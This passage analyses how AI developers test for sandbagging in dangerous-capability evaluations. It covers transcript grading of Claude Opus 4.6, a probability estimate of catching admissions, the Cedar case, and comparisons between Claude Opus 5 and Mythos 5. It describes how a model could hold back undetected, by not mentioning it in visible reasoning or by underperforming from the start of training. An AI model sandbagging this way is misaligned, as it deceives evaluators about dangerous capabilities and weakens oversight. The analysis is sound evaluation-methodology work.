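The claims support one another, since a model that is bad at deceiving and has no reason to deceive probably isn't faking its unreliability. But a model that could sandbag on tests of complex work could also sandbag on tests of deception. The argument therefore depends on the claim about goals, which behaviour can't settle without further assumptions. Anthropic also acknowledges that it is not highly confident in how well it elicited the abilities involved in deception.

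Anthropic looked directly for sandbagging in Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, by having a model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, including transcripts from the finished model and earlier versions. The blogger thezvi summarises the reasoning in *Claude Opus 4.6*: a sandbagging model wouldn't always mention sandbagging in its visible thinking, but it would probably do so at least once.

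The strength of this argument depends on how often a sandbagger would give itself away. Suppose a model held back in 10% of the transcripts and said so in 5% of those. The chance that a sample of 1,000 would contain no admission is

$$(1-0.10\times0.05)^{1000}\approx0.007$$

so finding none would be strong evidence against this kind of sandbagging. If the model said so only once in a thousand times, the chance would be about 90%, and finding none would mean very little. thezvi expects the assumption to fail just when it matters most. Cedar is a case where it would already have failed, because the blue team searched its transcripts at length and found nothing suspicious.

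Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) concludes that the model can't replace the few specialists able to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Its automated test scores were similar to those of Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic cites further evidence that Mythos 5 is stronger. This comparison guards against one misleading score, but Opus 5 could still rank below Mythos 5 if both models held back in the same way. Anthropic generally tests several versions saved during training, so a sudden drop in scores between them would be a warning sign, but a model that had held back from the start would show no drop.

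Refusal is easier to rule out. On a test of running political influence campaigns without human help, the finished Opus 5 refused, so its result doesn't measure its ability. Anthropic also tested a version without safeguards, which fell well short of what a campaign would need. Inability is the more likely explanation for that shortfall, provided that this version was trying to succeed.
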